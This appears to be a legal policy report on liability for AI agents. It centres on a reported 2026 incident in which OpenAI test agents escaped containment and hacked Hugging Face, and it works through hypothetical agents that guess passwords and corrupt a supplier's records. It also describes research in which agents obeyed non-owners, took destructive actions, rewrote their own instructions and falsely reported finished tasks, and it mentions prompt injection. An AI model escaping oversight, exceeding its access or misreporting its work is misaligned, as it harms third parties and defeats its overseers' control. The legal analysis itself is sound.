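Bot Mutiny describes a complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. The complaint relies on California's hacking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" someone else to access it. The word "causes" fits a company that set agents to work, but LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers knew what was happening or were wilfully blind to it (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

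Wilful blindness means suspecting that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirming it. According to the complaint, agents had reached the internet by 26 May and taken control of an internal tool by 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face a few days later. Restarting the tests looks close to wilful blindness if OpenAI's staff understood on 5 July what the agents had been doing, but if they had misread the signs, it looks like carelessness, which is not enough under this statute.

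LASST also cites AB 316, California's ban on the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The ban should stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents were the real hackers, but it does not establish the missing element of knowledge.

Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will receive nothing. LASST is seeking court orders, not damages, and the orders would forbid OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can claim damages under the hacking statute, so LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Private claimants under that law must have lost money or property. LASST says it meets this requirement because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public instead of working on other projects. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit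 "completely without merit".

Hugging Face is the obvious claimant. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the nonprofit went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action, for what Whitmer called structural reasons. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Delangue's view would weaken a CFAA claim but not a negligence claim, which does not depend on malice.

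### Negligence in testing and monitoring

A claimant can allege negligence in running a dangerous test, containing it badly, failing to watch it, or releasing an agent without suitable limits. The best collection of such allegations about the Hugging Face attack is the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. These allegations are unproven, and the state is not suing for negligence, but Hugging Face could use much the same evidence in a negligence suit of its own.

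Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The second account would be better evidence of poor monitoring, while the first would leave open why the discovery did not stop the attack sooner.

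Anthropic's case is simpler. The company has written that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An American court would normally admit a public statement like this as evidence against the company that made it. Irregular could also be a defendant, since both firms misunderstood whether the test was connected to the internet. Both could argue that the victims were partly to blame, because Claude got into their systems by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. In most states that argument would reduce the damages but not defeat the claim.

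Foreseeability depends on what a company knew at the time. OpenAI called the July attack unprecedented, and a court might accept that nobody expected hundreds of agents to cooperate in this way. California replies that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A developer that runs a similar test in December 2026 will find it much harder to claim surprise, because by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their models had hacked real systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

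It is harder to say what reasonable care requires. Farrell (2026) reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* that OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California had singled the company out, although other AI firms face similar challenges. In a negligence case this would be a weak defence, because an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though few others in the industry carried them.

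Lior, who compares AI agents with human ones, thinks victims will not always need access to a model's inner workings. Axios quotes Lior as saying that if an automated car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances. The traditional version of this inference, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), applies when an accident does not normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. It seems to fit a hacking test that escapes and attacks a stranger, since the developer controlled the model, the task and the environment. It fits the fitness class less well, because the user, the firm that ran the agent and the developer of the model may all have contributed, and a court could not tell from the hack alone which of them was careless.

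### When the victim has lost only money

Suppose AI agents escape from a developer's test and break into a small online shop's systems. The shop spends $60,000 on investigators and new security, and loses $40,000 in sales while its website is down. Because the agents damaged no equipment, this is all "pure economic loss", and the shop may recover none of it in a negligence claim, even if the developer was plainly careless.

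American courts limit such claims mainly because one mistake can cause financial losses to a great many people. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The gas company could foresee those losses, but the court saw no sensible way to decide which businesses could claim. The shop has a better argument than those businesses did, because the agents entered its own computers. But in many states the rule depends on the type of loss, and a court may well apply it to the shop's claim too.

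California makes an exception if the parties had a "special relationship", for example because the defendant's work was meant to benefit the claimant. In 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court also let employees sue a medical centre after criminals stole their personal data from its computers. The centre had required the employees to hand over the data, whereas the shop had no dealings with the developer.

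The shop could try to show that the agents damaged its property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent thousands of unwelcome emails to Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim for interference with its computers because the emails had not damaged them or impaired how they worked. If the agents only copied files, the shop might therefore have no claim. If they ruined a $10,000 server and that took the website down, the shop could claim for the server and probably for the lost sales.

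Contract terms can make a victim's position better or worse. The shop never accepted the developer's terms of service, so any cap on the developer's liability in them does not affect the shop's claim. The cap may still affect who bears the loss in the end. If the shop recovers from a travel firm that ran the agent, the firm's contract may limit what it can recover from the developer to the fees it paid last year.

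In a case like the fitness class, contract law may help more than tort law. The person who lost the place has a contract with the gym and can ask it for another place or a refund. If the user is also a member and the gym's terms forbid tampering with bookings, the gym can claim its loss from the user without having to prove that he was careless, because liability for breach of contract does not usually depend on fault. The user might argue that the agent's conduct was not his own, but a court would probably be sceptical, given the rules on contracts made by software.

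### Is the agent a product?

Under product liability, a victim would not have to prove carelessness, but the doctrine traditionally covers physical goods, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims over a chatbot made by Character.AI, to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. Florida's own lawsuit against OpenAI includes two product liability claims. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls them the most consequential part of the case, because a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would expose OpenAI to many other claims. The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, and Florida filed it before the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley told the Senate hearing that agents are "a product" (Roll Call's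 *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026)).

Even if Hawley is right, the claim would probably fail in the main 2026 cases, because strict product liability applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product. The agents that entered Hugging Face were in an internal test, and one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The Claude models were also running in tests, without the safeguards that customers get. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, which blurs the distinction between testing a model and distributing it.

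The agent in the fitness class case is much more like a product, since somebody supplied it to a consumer. But American product liability law also excludes most pure economic loss, which is all that losing a place in a class amounts to. Product liability will be more useful when an agent that a company has sold injures someone or damages property, for example by switching off a freezer full of vaccines.

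### Are AI agents abnormally dangerous?

American courts can impose strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, without waiting for legislators. Many use six factors from the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts:

- how great the risk of harm is;
- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care could remove the risk;
- how common the activity is;
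- whether the place is suitable for it;
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

The Restatement (Third) reduces these to two conditions. The activity must be uncommon, and it must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Tests that invite powerful models to hack are uncommon and can be dangerous, but a strict liability claim is harder to make if care could have removed the risk. In a 1990 case, a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable because careful handling could have prevented the leak, which made negligence law adequate. The same reasoning would favour Anthropic, whose own account suggests that ordinary checks might have prevented its incidents. That evidence would strengthen a victim's negligence claim but weaken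 a strict liability claim. The strict liability claim would be stronger if the agents had escaped from the most careful containment available.

Both Restatements also limit this form of strict liability to injury and physical damage. If an agent shut down a hospital's emergency room, a patient injured as a result might be able to use the rule. Hugging Face could not use it to recover what it spent on the investigation.

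Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push companies to test their products better, much as it has in computer security. That comparison is not very reassuring, because courts have often used the economic loss rule to reject claims over poor security.

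Ohm is more optimistic about judges. He told the senators that the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, and that state tort law could make AI companies accountable. But he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, which suggests he does not expect courts to go that far on their own. Ohm and Calo may therefore disagree less about what the courts will do than about whether it will be enough.

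Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for AI, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning applies fully when a careful company's agent does something nobody foresaw. The Hugging Face attack is probably not the best example, because there is considerable evidence of carelessness. The warning also applies in practice when the company was careless but the victim lost only money.

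The table shows how the online shop's $100,000 claim would probably turn out.

| Claim against the developer | What the shop must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation | $100,000 if it can prove intent, otherwise nothing |
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care | Nothing in many states |
| Product liability | A defect in a product that the developer supplied | Nothing |
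| Abnormally dangerous activity | A serious risk that care could not remove | Nothing |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | A court order, but no damages |

### Regulators and attorneys general

Public authorities can act even if no victim sues, and the economic loss rule does not restrict them. California has sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state argues in part that OpenAI misled people by saying it ran its tests under strict control, and it can prove that statement false without showing that anyone intended to hack Hugging Face. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares. OpenAI might answer that the attack is over, which is probably why the state emphasises the 80 other losses of control in its complaint. California wants a court order and civil penalties,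 but the penalties would go to public funds, not to the companies whose systems the agents entered.

Other authorities are at an earlier stage. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny. Ohm thinks that ban is a promising way to hold developers accountable, but private victims cannot sue under it.

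The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish how careful developers must be, or how to divide responsibility between them and their users. In October a White House task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". That warning doesn't give victims a right to compensation, but members of Congress have drafted bills that would.

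The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it has only requested information, including whether the agents had entered any organisations in the European Union, and is assessing the replies. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests. The Commission might answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. A fine would not compensate the organisations that the agents entered. They would need a claim under national law, because the new product liability directive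 protects only natural persons.

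## How do software agents differ from cars in ways that matter for liability?

The case for applying the vehicle rules to AI agents rests on what the two technologies have in common. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-driving cars and AI agents both act without a person controlling each step.
2. Whoever makes the system controls how it behaves.
3. The victim usually cannot prove that anyone was at fault.
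4. The law should therefore allocate losses from agents in the same way as losses from cars.

The first premise is true of many agents. The second is much weaker for agents than for cars, and the third omits the more basic difficulty of finding out whose agent it was. The conclusion is also vague, because countries allocate losses from cars differently. If the maker's control were decisive, the maker would pay first, but Germany starts with the keeper's liability and Britain with the insurer's.

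Suppose a small furniture workshop uses an AI agent to buy its materials. An integrator, a firm that assembles software for other businesses, built the agent on an AI laboratory's model. The laboratory is the developer, the integrator is the deployer and the workshop is the user. The workshop tells the agent to get 500 hinges by Friday. The supplier's website shows none in stock, so the agent guesses an employee's password, enters the supplier's system and tries to take hinges from another customer's order, corrupting thousands of records in the process. The supplier spends $120,000 restoring the records and loses $80,000 in sales.

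### Acting without supervision

A Level 4 taxi normally drives itself for the whole trip, but people supervise agents to very different degrees. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. It applied the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The user of a single product might be an operator during ordinary chat and little more than an observer during a long research task. Some browser agents gave users no way to step in until the task was over. On six business platforms, a new email or a changed database entry could start an agent with nobody involved.

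The first premise therefore holds if the workshop's agent runs overnight, but not if the owner approves each step. Cars also range from driver assistance to automated driving, so this variation is not a strong reason to treat agents differently.

### Who controls the behaviour?

A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination, but the manufacturer determines how the car brakes. A workshop that uses a software agent to get hinges has more influence over the agent than the passenger has over the car. The workshop chooses the goal and the deadline, decides which accounts the agent can use, and may be able to switch off requests for approval. Telling the agent to get the hinges "whatever it takes" could also change what it does.

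Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer. The platform cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten's argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control.

Outsiders can influence an agent too. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts text on a web page or in an email, and the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to misuse agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. The agents could also rewrite the files containing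 their own operating instructions, so their behaviour could change without a new decision by the developer or the owner.

Japan's study group compared the hacking of a well-secured car to theft, which would relieve the operator of liability. That comparison works less well for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a software agent reads, because the attacker may not have to break into anything. Prompt injection is more like putting up a false road sign. A car that followed the sign would not be considered stolen, and a court might reasonably expect the car's maker to have prepared for false signs.

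Responsibility is harder to divide when several agents interact. Suppose the supplier's customer service agent gives the workshop's agent the password on request. Each agent may have contributed to the loss, and either may have passed part of its task to other agents. Shapira and colleagues also observed unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. A keeper rule similarly makes each firm answer for its own agent, although a court would still have to divide the loss between the firms.

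The second premise is weakest for open-weight models. Their developers publish the models' numerical parameters, or weights, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The developer cannot recall or update those copies or monitor their use, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. A carmaker that sends updates to its fleet keeps much more control.

The developer chose to publish the weights knowing that it could not take them back. That is a good reason to hold it responsible for dangers it should have found before publication, but a weaker reason to make it pay whenever a stranger retrains the model to commit fraud. A keeper rule works better here because it does not depend on the developer's control, but the victim still has to find the keeper.

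### Finding out whose agent it was

A cyclist hit by a car can usually identify it by its number plate, but a furniture supplier harmed by a software agent might see only unfamiliar traffic and a login under an employee's name. Strict liability would spare the supplier from having to prove fault, but would not help it identify whom to sue.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the necessary evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim can see what the agent did but not which account was behind it, while the company can see the account but not what happened elsewhere. After the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated part of the same event, and the source became clear only when they connected their findings.

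Once the supplier knows whose agent it was, fault may be easier to prove than in a car crash. The records may contain the workshop's instructions in plain English and a list of every command. An agent's account of its work is less reliable, since Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting that they had finished tasks when they had not. Legislators could fix a lack of evidence by giving victims a right to the records while keeping fault liability, so the harm that remains after reasonable care is a better argument for strict liability.

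Websites can reliably identify few agents. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents had stable, published details by which a website could recognise their traffic, while six used settings that made them look like ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let a website verify where they came from. But the signature identifies the product, not the customer using it, much as a car's badge shows its make but not its keeper.

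Several groups are working on identifiers that would also show who authorised an agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that computer systems often record an agent's action as though the user had taken it. It proposes credentials that name both the person and the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends non-transferable credentials that are limited in scope and time.

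The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning a project on agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) want to link agents to specific users and ask how to make logs tamper-proof. Their proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. But the project will begin with agents inside businesses that can monitor them and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The project might therefore help the workshop keep records of its own agent before it helps the supplier identify an intruder.

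Estonia is considering something closer to vehicle registration. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes a draft under which an agent would have a code linked to a person in a shared register, and the authorities could check whom it was acting for. Critics warn that the register could create security risks and fail to achieve its purpose. At first only individuals could register agents, and only one each, so the workshop's agent would not qualify. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

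Registering agents would also reduce privacy, because a code that every website could trace to a person would reveal much more than a number plate does. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on discussions at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and asks what identifying agents would mean for the people they act for.

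Chocron and colleagues propose a method that requires no register:

1. An authorised investigator places a distinctive phrase, such as an invented returns code, where the agent will read it.
2. The investigator notes roughly when the agent reads it.
3. The company hosting the model searches its logs from that period for the phrase.
4. A match leads to the account behind the agent.

A malicious user could filter out a strange code before it reached the model. The investigator could instead use information the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject and page layout. Removing that information would also make the agent less useful. In tests, the simple codes worked almost perfectly against users who were not trying to hide.

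The method fails if the user runs an open-weight model on their own computers, because no outside company has a log. It may also fail if the supplier discovers the damage a week later, because the agent may never return to read a planted phrase. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to know whether identifiers and logs for agents would work at scale.

### Comparing the features of the vehicle rules

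The vehicle rules depend on many things besides the person named in the statute. The table shows which of these features software agents have or could acquire.

| Feature of the vehicle rules | Do agents have an equivalent? | Could they have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | No general system | Yes for narrow tasks; difficult for open-ended ones |
| Registered keeper | Not generally | Yes, if users cooperate or websites require registration |
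| Defined operating domain | Sometimes, through limits on access | Yes, if those limits are enforceable |
| Clear moment of activation | Sometimes | Partly; a log can show when a task started, but not always who was in control |
| Compulsory insurance | No general duty | Yes, if insurers offer suitable cover |
| Event recorder | Many keep partial logs | Yes, but a user who controls the whole system could delete them |
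| Human benchmark | For some ordinary work | Not for tasks that no person could do |
| Mostly physical harm | No | No; the law would have to cover other losses |

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a British regulator must consider whether a car can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances where it is meant to. Interface points out that agents have no comparable authorisation. The European Union's AI Act does apply to agents, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that an agent will typically be an AI system containing a general-purpose model. But most agents do not need official approval like a car's.

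If a regulator tested a workshop's agent when it could only order hinges from three suppliers, the results would be much less informative once the workshop had connected the agent to its bank account and a new model. Approval could still help identify a responsible company. *Embodied AI* (2025) suggests that policymakers adapt Britain's authorised self-driving entity to other autonomous machines, and a similar role could exist for purely digital agents.

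The operating domain is easier to copy for software agents. A car may be able to drive itself only on certain roads or in good weather, and it stops safely when it reaches those limits. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) replaces the roads and weather with the conditions under which a software policy is valid, and the safe stop with a return to an earlier stable state. That return could restore the supplier's records if the supplier had a recent backup. It would not fix a leaked customer list, because anyone who had read the list would still have the information.

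It is harder to say when someone has activated an agent than a self-driving car. Under section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person can be the user-in-charge only while the self-driving feature is engaged. The program that Shapira and colleagues used runs an agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. The workshop's owner might write the checklist in March, and the agent might enter the supplier's system one night in June. The agents in the experiment rarely used these scheduled runs to pursue goals independently, and people started most of their actions.

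Handing control back is less of a problem for most agents than for cars. The nearest equivalent of a takeover request is a request for approval, and an agent buying hinges can wait until morning for the answer. The danger is that the agent will not ask, and Shapira and colleagues found that their agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports more encouraging results from a study by Claude Code's own developer, in which the agent stopped to ask for clarification on complex tasks more often than users interrupted it.

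For cars, the *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) give the benchmark as "careful and competent human drivers". The workshop's agent would clearly fail a similar test, since a careful buyer would not have guessed a supplier's password. Average safety is harder to compare because nobody keeps figures on damage per thousand purchase orders. There may be no human standard for an agent that coordinates hundreds of copies of itself.

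The last row of the table may matter most to the supplier. Germany's keeper rule covers injury and property damage, so if legislators copied its wording for agents, a court would have to decide whether corrupted records count as damaged property. If they don't, the supplier might lose the entire $200,000 claim even without having to prove fault. A rule for agents would have to state which financial and data losses it covers.

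### The autonomy scale

In a policy brief for Interface, Lisa Soder, Julia Smakman and colleagues propose adapting the vehicle rules through a five-level scale. They classify an agent by the breadth of its tasks, its access to outside tools, and whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts. They count both the laboratory and the integrator as developers, and suggest holding them jointly responsible so that a victim does not have to work out which one made the mistake.

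| Level | Type of agent | Who should be liable? | Is strict liability appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The simplest, with narrow tasks and close supervision | Mainly the user | Probably not |
| 2 | Still a few narrow tasks, with substantial supervision | Mainly the user | Probably not |
| 3 | Broader abilities, with the user still able to exercise control | Mainly the user in one passage; a shift towards developers in another | Probably not |
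| 4 | Broad goals, perhaps with limits on access or approval for plans and payments | Increasingly the developers | Depends on how far those checks reduce the risk |
| 5 | Open-ended goals and access, with little supervision | Mainly the developers, though a careless user can still be liable | Possibly |

The workshop's agent would be at about Level 4 if it needed approval for plans and payments, and closer to Level 5 if it could use any website without asking. In the first case, the workshop might have failed to read a plan that mentioned the supplier's internal system. In the second, the integrator would have to explain why it sold an agent with so few restrictions.

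The scale helps show what care each party could have taken. Interface also expects it to encourage better controls, because a developer who would face more liability at Level 5 might add approval steps and sell a Level 4 agent instead.

Moving liability gradually from user to manufacturer departs from the British model, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets a threshold. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that a car is not self-driving if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Even above the threshold, the insurer, not the manufacturer, pays the victim.

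An agent's autonomy is also an imperfect measure of how much control its user has. An employee who has to approve 300 of an agent's orders a day may approve nearly all of them without reading them. The employee formally controls every purchase, but the agent's design determines most of the results. Conversely, a user who lets an agent run unsupervised may have chosen its tools, limits and instructions carefully beforehand.

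Users can often choose an agent's level of autonomy. If less supervision always meant less liability, the workshop could protect itself by switching off approvals. Interface recognises this danger and would keep users responsible for choosing and deploying an agent carefully. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead defines the permitted level of autonomy by how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. On that view, a firm that gives an agent more freedom takes on more responsibility.

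Autonomy and risk are also only loosely connected. An agent that sorts holiday photographs without supervision is very autonomous but fairly harmless, while one that carries out a single approved command on a hospital's computers could do great damage. Shapira and colleagues placed their agents only at Level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, meaning that the agents could carry out well-defined subtasks but could not reliably tell when to ask for help. The agents still took destructive actions because they had unrestricted access to their machines.

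*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) finds that autonomy increases some risks, has mixed effects on others and leaves some largely unchanged because they come from the underlying model. Feng and colleagues likewise separate an agent's autonomy from its abilities and operating environment. A liability rule based on autonomy alone would not distinguish an agent that can only read a supplier's catalogue from one that can alter the supplier's records.

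### Who pays for the supplier's $200,000 loss?

Suppose the integrator's contract with the workshop limits its liability to last year's fees of $12,000. Assume also that the rules below cover all the supplier's losses, and that everyone can pay.

Under a keeper rule, the workshop would probably pay, because it has the agent at its disposal and bears its running costs. The supplier would not have to prove negligence. If the integrator had been careless, the workshop could try to recover its money from the integrator, but the contract would normally limit recovery to $12,000, leaving the workshop with a loss of $188,000.

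An insurer-first rule would require the workshop's insurer to pay the supplier. How much the insurer could then recover from the integrator would depend on its right of recourse. If the insurer could use only the workshop's contractual claim, it too would recover at most $12,000. Under a rule like Britain's, it would take over whatever claim the supplier had against the integrator. The supplier never agreed to that limit, so the insurer might recover the full $200,000, but it would have to prove negligence or a defect and overcome any restriction on claims for financial loss.

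A rule that holds the maker liable must define who the maker is. The integrator provided the finished agent, but the laboratory provided the part that determined most of its actions. If the integrator counts as the maker, it pays the $200,000 and seeks recovery under its contract with the laboratory. If the laboratory counts as the maker, it pays for a loss caused by an agent it may never have seen. Joint liability would let the supplier choose which of them to pursue. If the rule still required a defect, the supplier would also have to prove one.

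| Rule | Who pays the supplier | Who bears the loss if nobody was careless | Who bears it if the integrator was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | The workshop | The workshop | The workshop, $188,000; the integrator, $12,000 |
| Insurer first, with recourse like Britain's | The workshop's insurer | The insurer | The integrator, if the insurer can prove the supplier's claim |
| Maker, defined as the integrator and without a defect test | The integrator | The integrator, subject to its contract with the laboratory | The integrator |

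These results would change if the workshop's owner had told the agent to break into the supplier's system. The workshop should then bear the whole loss in the end. A maker or insurer might still have to pay the supplier first, but it should be able to recover the money from the workshop. Responsibility is less clear if the owner had only switched off approvals. The integrator could blame the owner for doing so, and the owner could object that the product let an unsupervised agent try passwords at all.

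Under any of the three rules, the supplier would receive less if it was partly at fault. If it had used an easily guessed password and a court assigned it a quarter of the blame, it would receive $150,000. The reduction might be larger if its customer service agent had given away the password. If a competitor had hidden an instruction in an online catalogue, the competitor should ultimately pay, but each rule would need to specify whether the supplier could still claim from the keeper, insurer or maker in the meantime.

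If the integrator had instead downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards, the case against the laboratory would be much weaker, and the integrator would be the obvious maker. If the workshop had done this itself, it would be both keeper and maker, so a maker rule would give the supplier no one else to sue unless the rule also covered the laboratory. If the workshop ran the model on its own computers and left no trace of its identity, the supplier might recover nothing under any of these rules.

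## Which liability rules have been proposed for AI agents?

Neither the European Union nor the US Congress has enacted a liability rule written for AI agents, but European and American lawmakers have drafted rules that would impose liability without proof of fault. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed holding the operator of a high-risk system liable. Most of the American proposals focus on the developer, and some would leave whoever set the agent to work with little or no liability.

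The supplier's $200,000 loss is a useful test of the proposed liability rules. A workshop's AI purchasing agent, which an integrator had built on a laboratory's model, guessed a password, entered the supplier's system and corrupted its records.

### Europe's operator rule

An expert group set up by the European Commission published the first detailed plan in November 2019. It recommended strict liability for the *operator*, the person who controls the risk of a technology and benefits from its use. The group distinguished a frontend operator, who decides how to use the technology, from a backend operator, who keeps defining its features and provides essential support. Whichever had more control over the risk would be liable. In the supplier's case, either the workshop or the integrator could be liable, and the supplier might not know which until a court had looked at how they divided the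 work.

The experts intended strict liability mainly for vehicles and drones. They recommended that anyone who uses a machine to do an employee's job be liable for it as an employer is for an employee. A court would compare the machine's performance with a human worker's until machines did the job better than people, and with that of similar machines afterward. This rule would have helped the bookshop whose ceiling leaked after an agent turned off the heating, because the bookshop would not have had to show that software can commit a tort.

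In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a regulation and supplied a draft. Under the draft, operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable for harm caused by the system's physical or virtual activity, and would have to carry insurance. They could avoid liability by proving force majeure, but not by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. If several operators were liable, a victim could claim the whole sum from any of them, and the operators would then divide the cost among themselves.

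The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury, and at €1 million for property damage and for serious immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Everyone harmed by the same operation of the system would have had to share these sums, so four people with injuries worth €1 million each would have received €500,000 each. Germany's cap for injuries caused by an automated car is five times the draft's €2 million.

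The workshop's agent would probably not have been on the Parliament's list of high-risk systems. The operator of an unlisted system would have been liable unless it proved that it was not at fault, for example by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates. But if an outsider had interfered with the system and could not be traced or had no money, the operator would have had to pay even if it was not at fault. A workshop whose agent had followed an instruction planted on a web page might therefore have been liable despite taking every precaution.

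### Why the AI Liability Directive fell

The European Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have kept fault liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a victim showed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach led to the AI's harmful output, the victim could have asked the court to presume that it did. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where causation was excessively difficult to prove.

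The supplier would still have lost a case against a careful workshop. The Commission put off the question of strict liability and compulsory insurance until a review five years after the new rules took effect.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. After more than two years, neither the Parliament nor the member states had adopted a position. But the Commission had also promised to cut regulation, and industry groups and some governments argued that the AI Act and the new product liability directive were enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that a directive would still have left countries with different rules. Axel Voss, the German member who had drafted the 2020 resolution, blamed lobbying by technology companies. The announcement came the same week that US Vice President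 JD Vance attacked European AI rules at a summit in Paris, and critics suspected American pressure.

Nothing has replaced the proposal. The new product liability directive would not help the supplier, because it is a company. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Virkkunen repeatedly told a Dublin summit in October 2026 that the AI Act was sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Jahangir that Voss, Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and other members of the Parliament disagree. They think the 2026 incidents revealed gaps that leave European businesses and citizens without full protection. They have the better argument on compensation, because the supplier would receive nothing from a fine under the AI Act.

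### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), in September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

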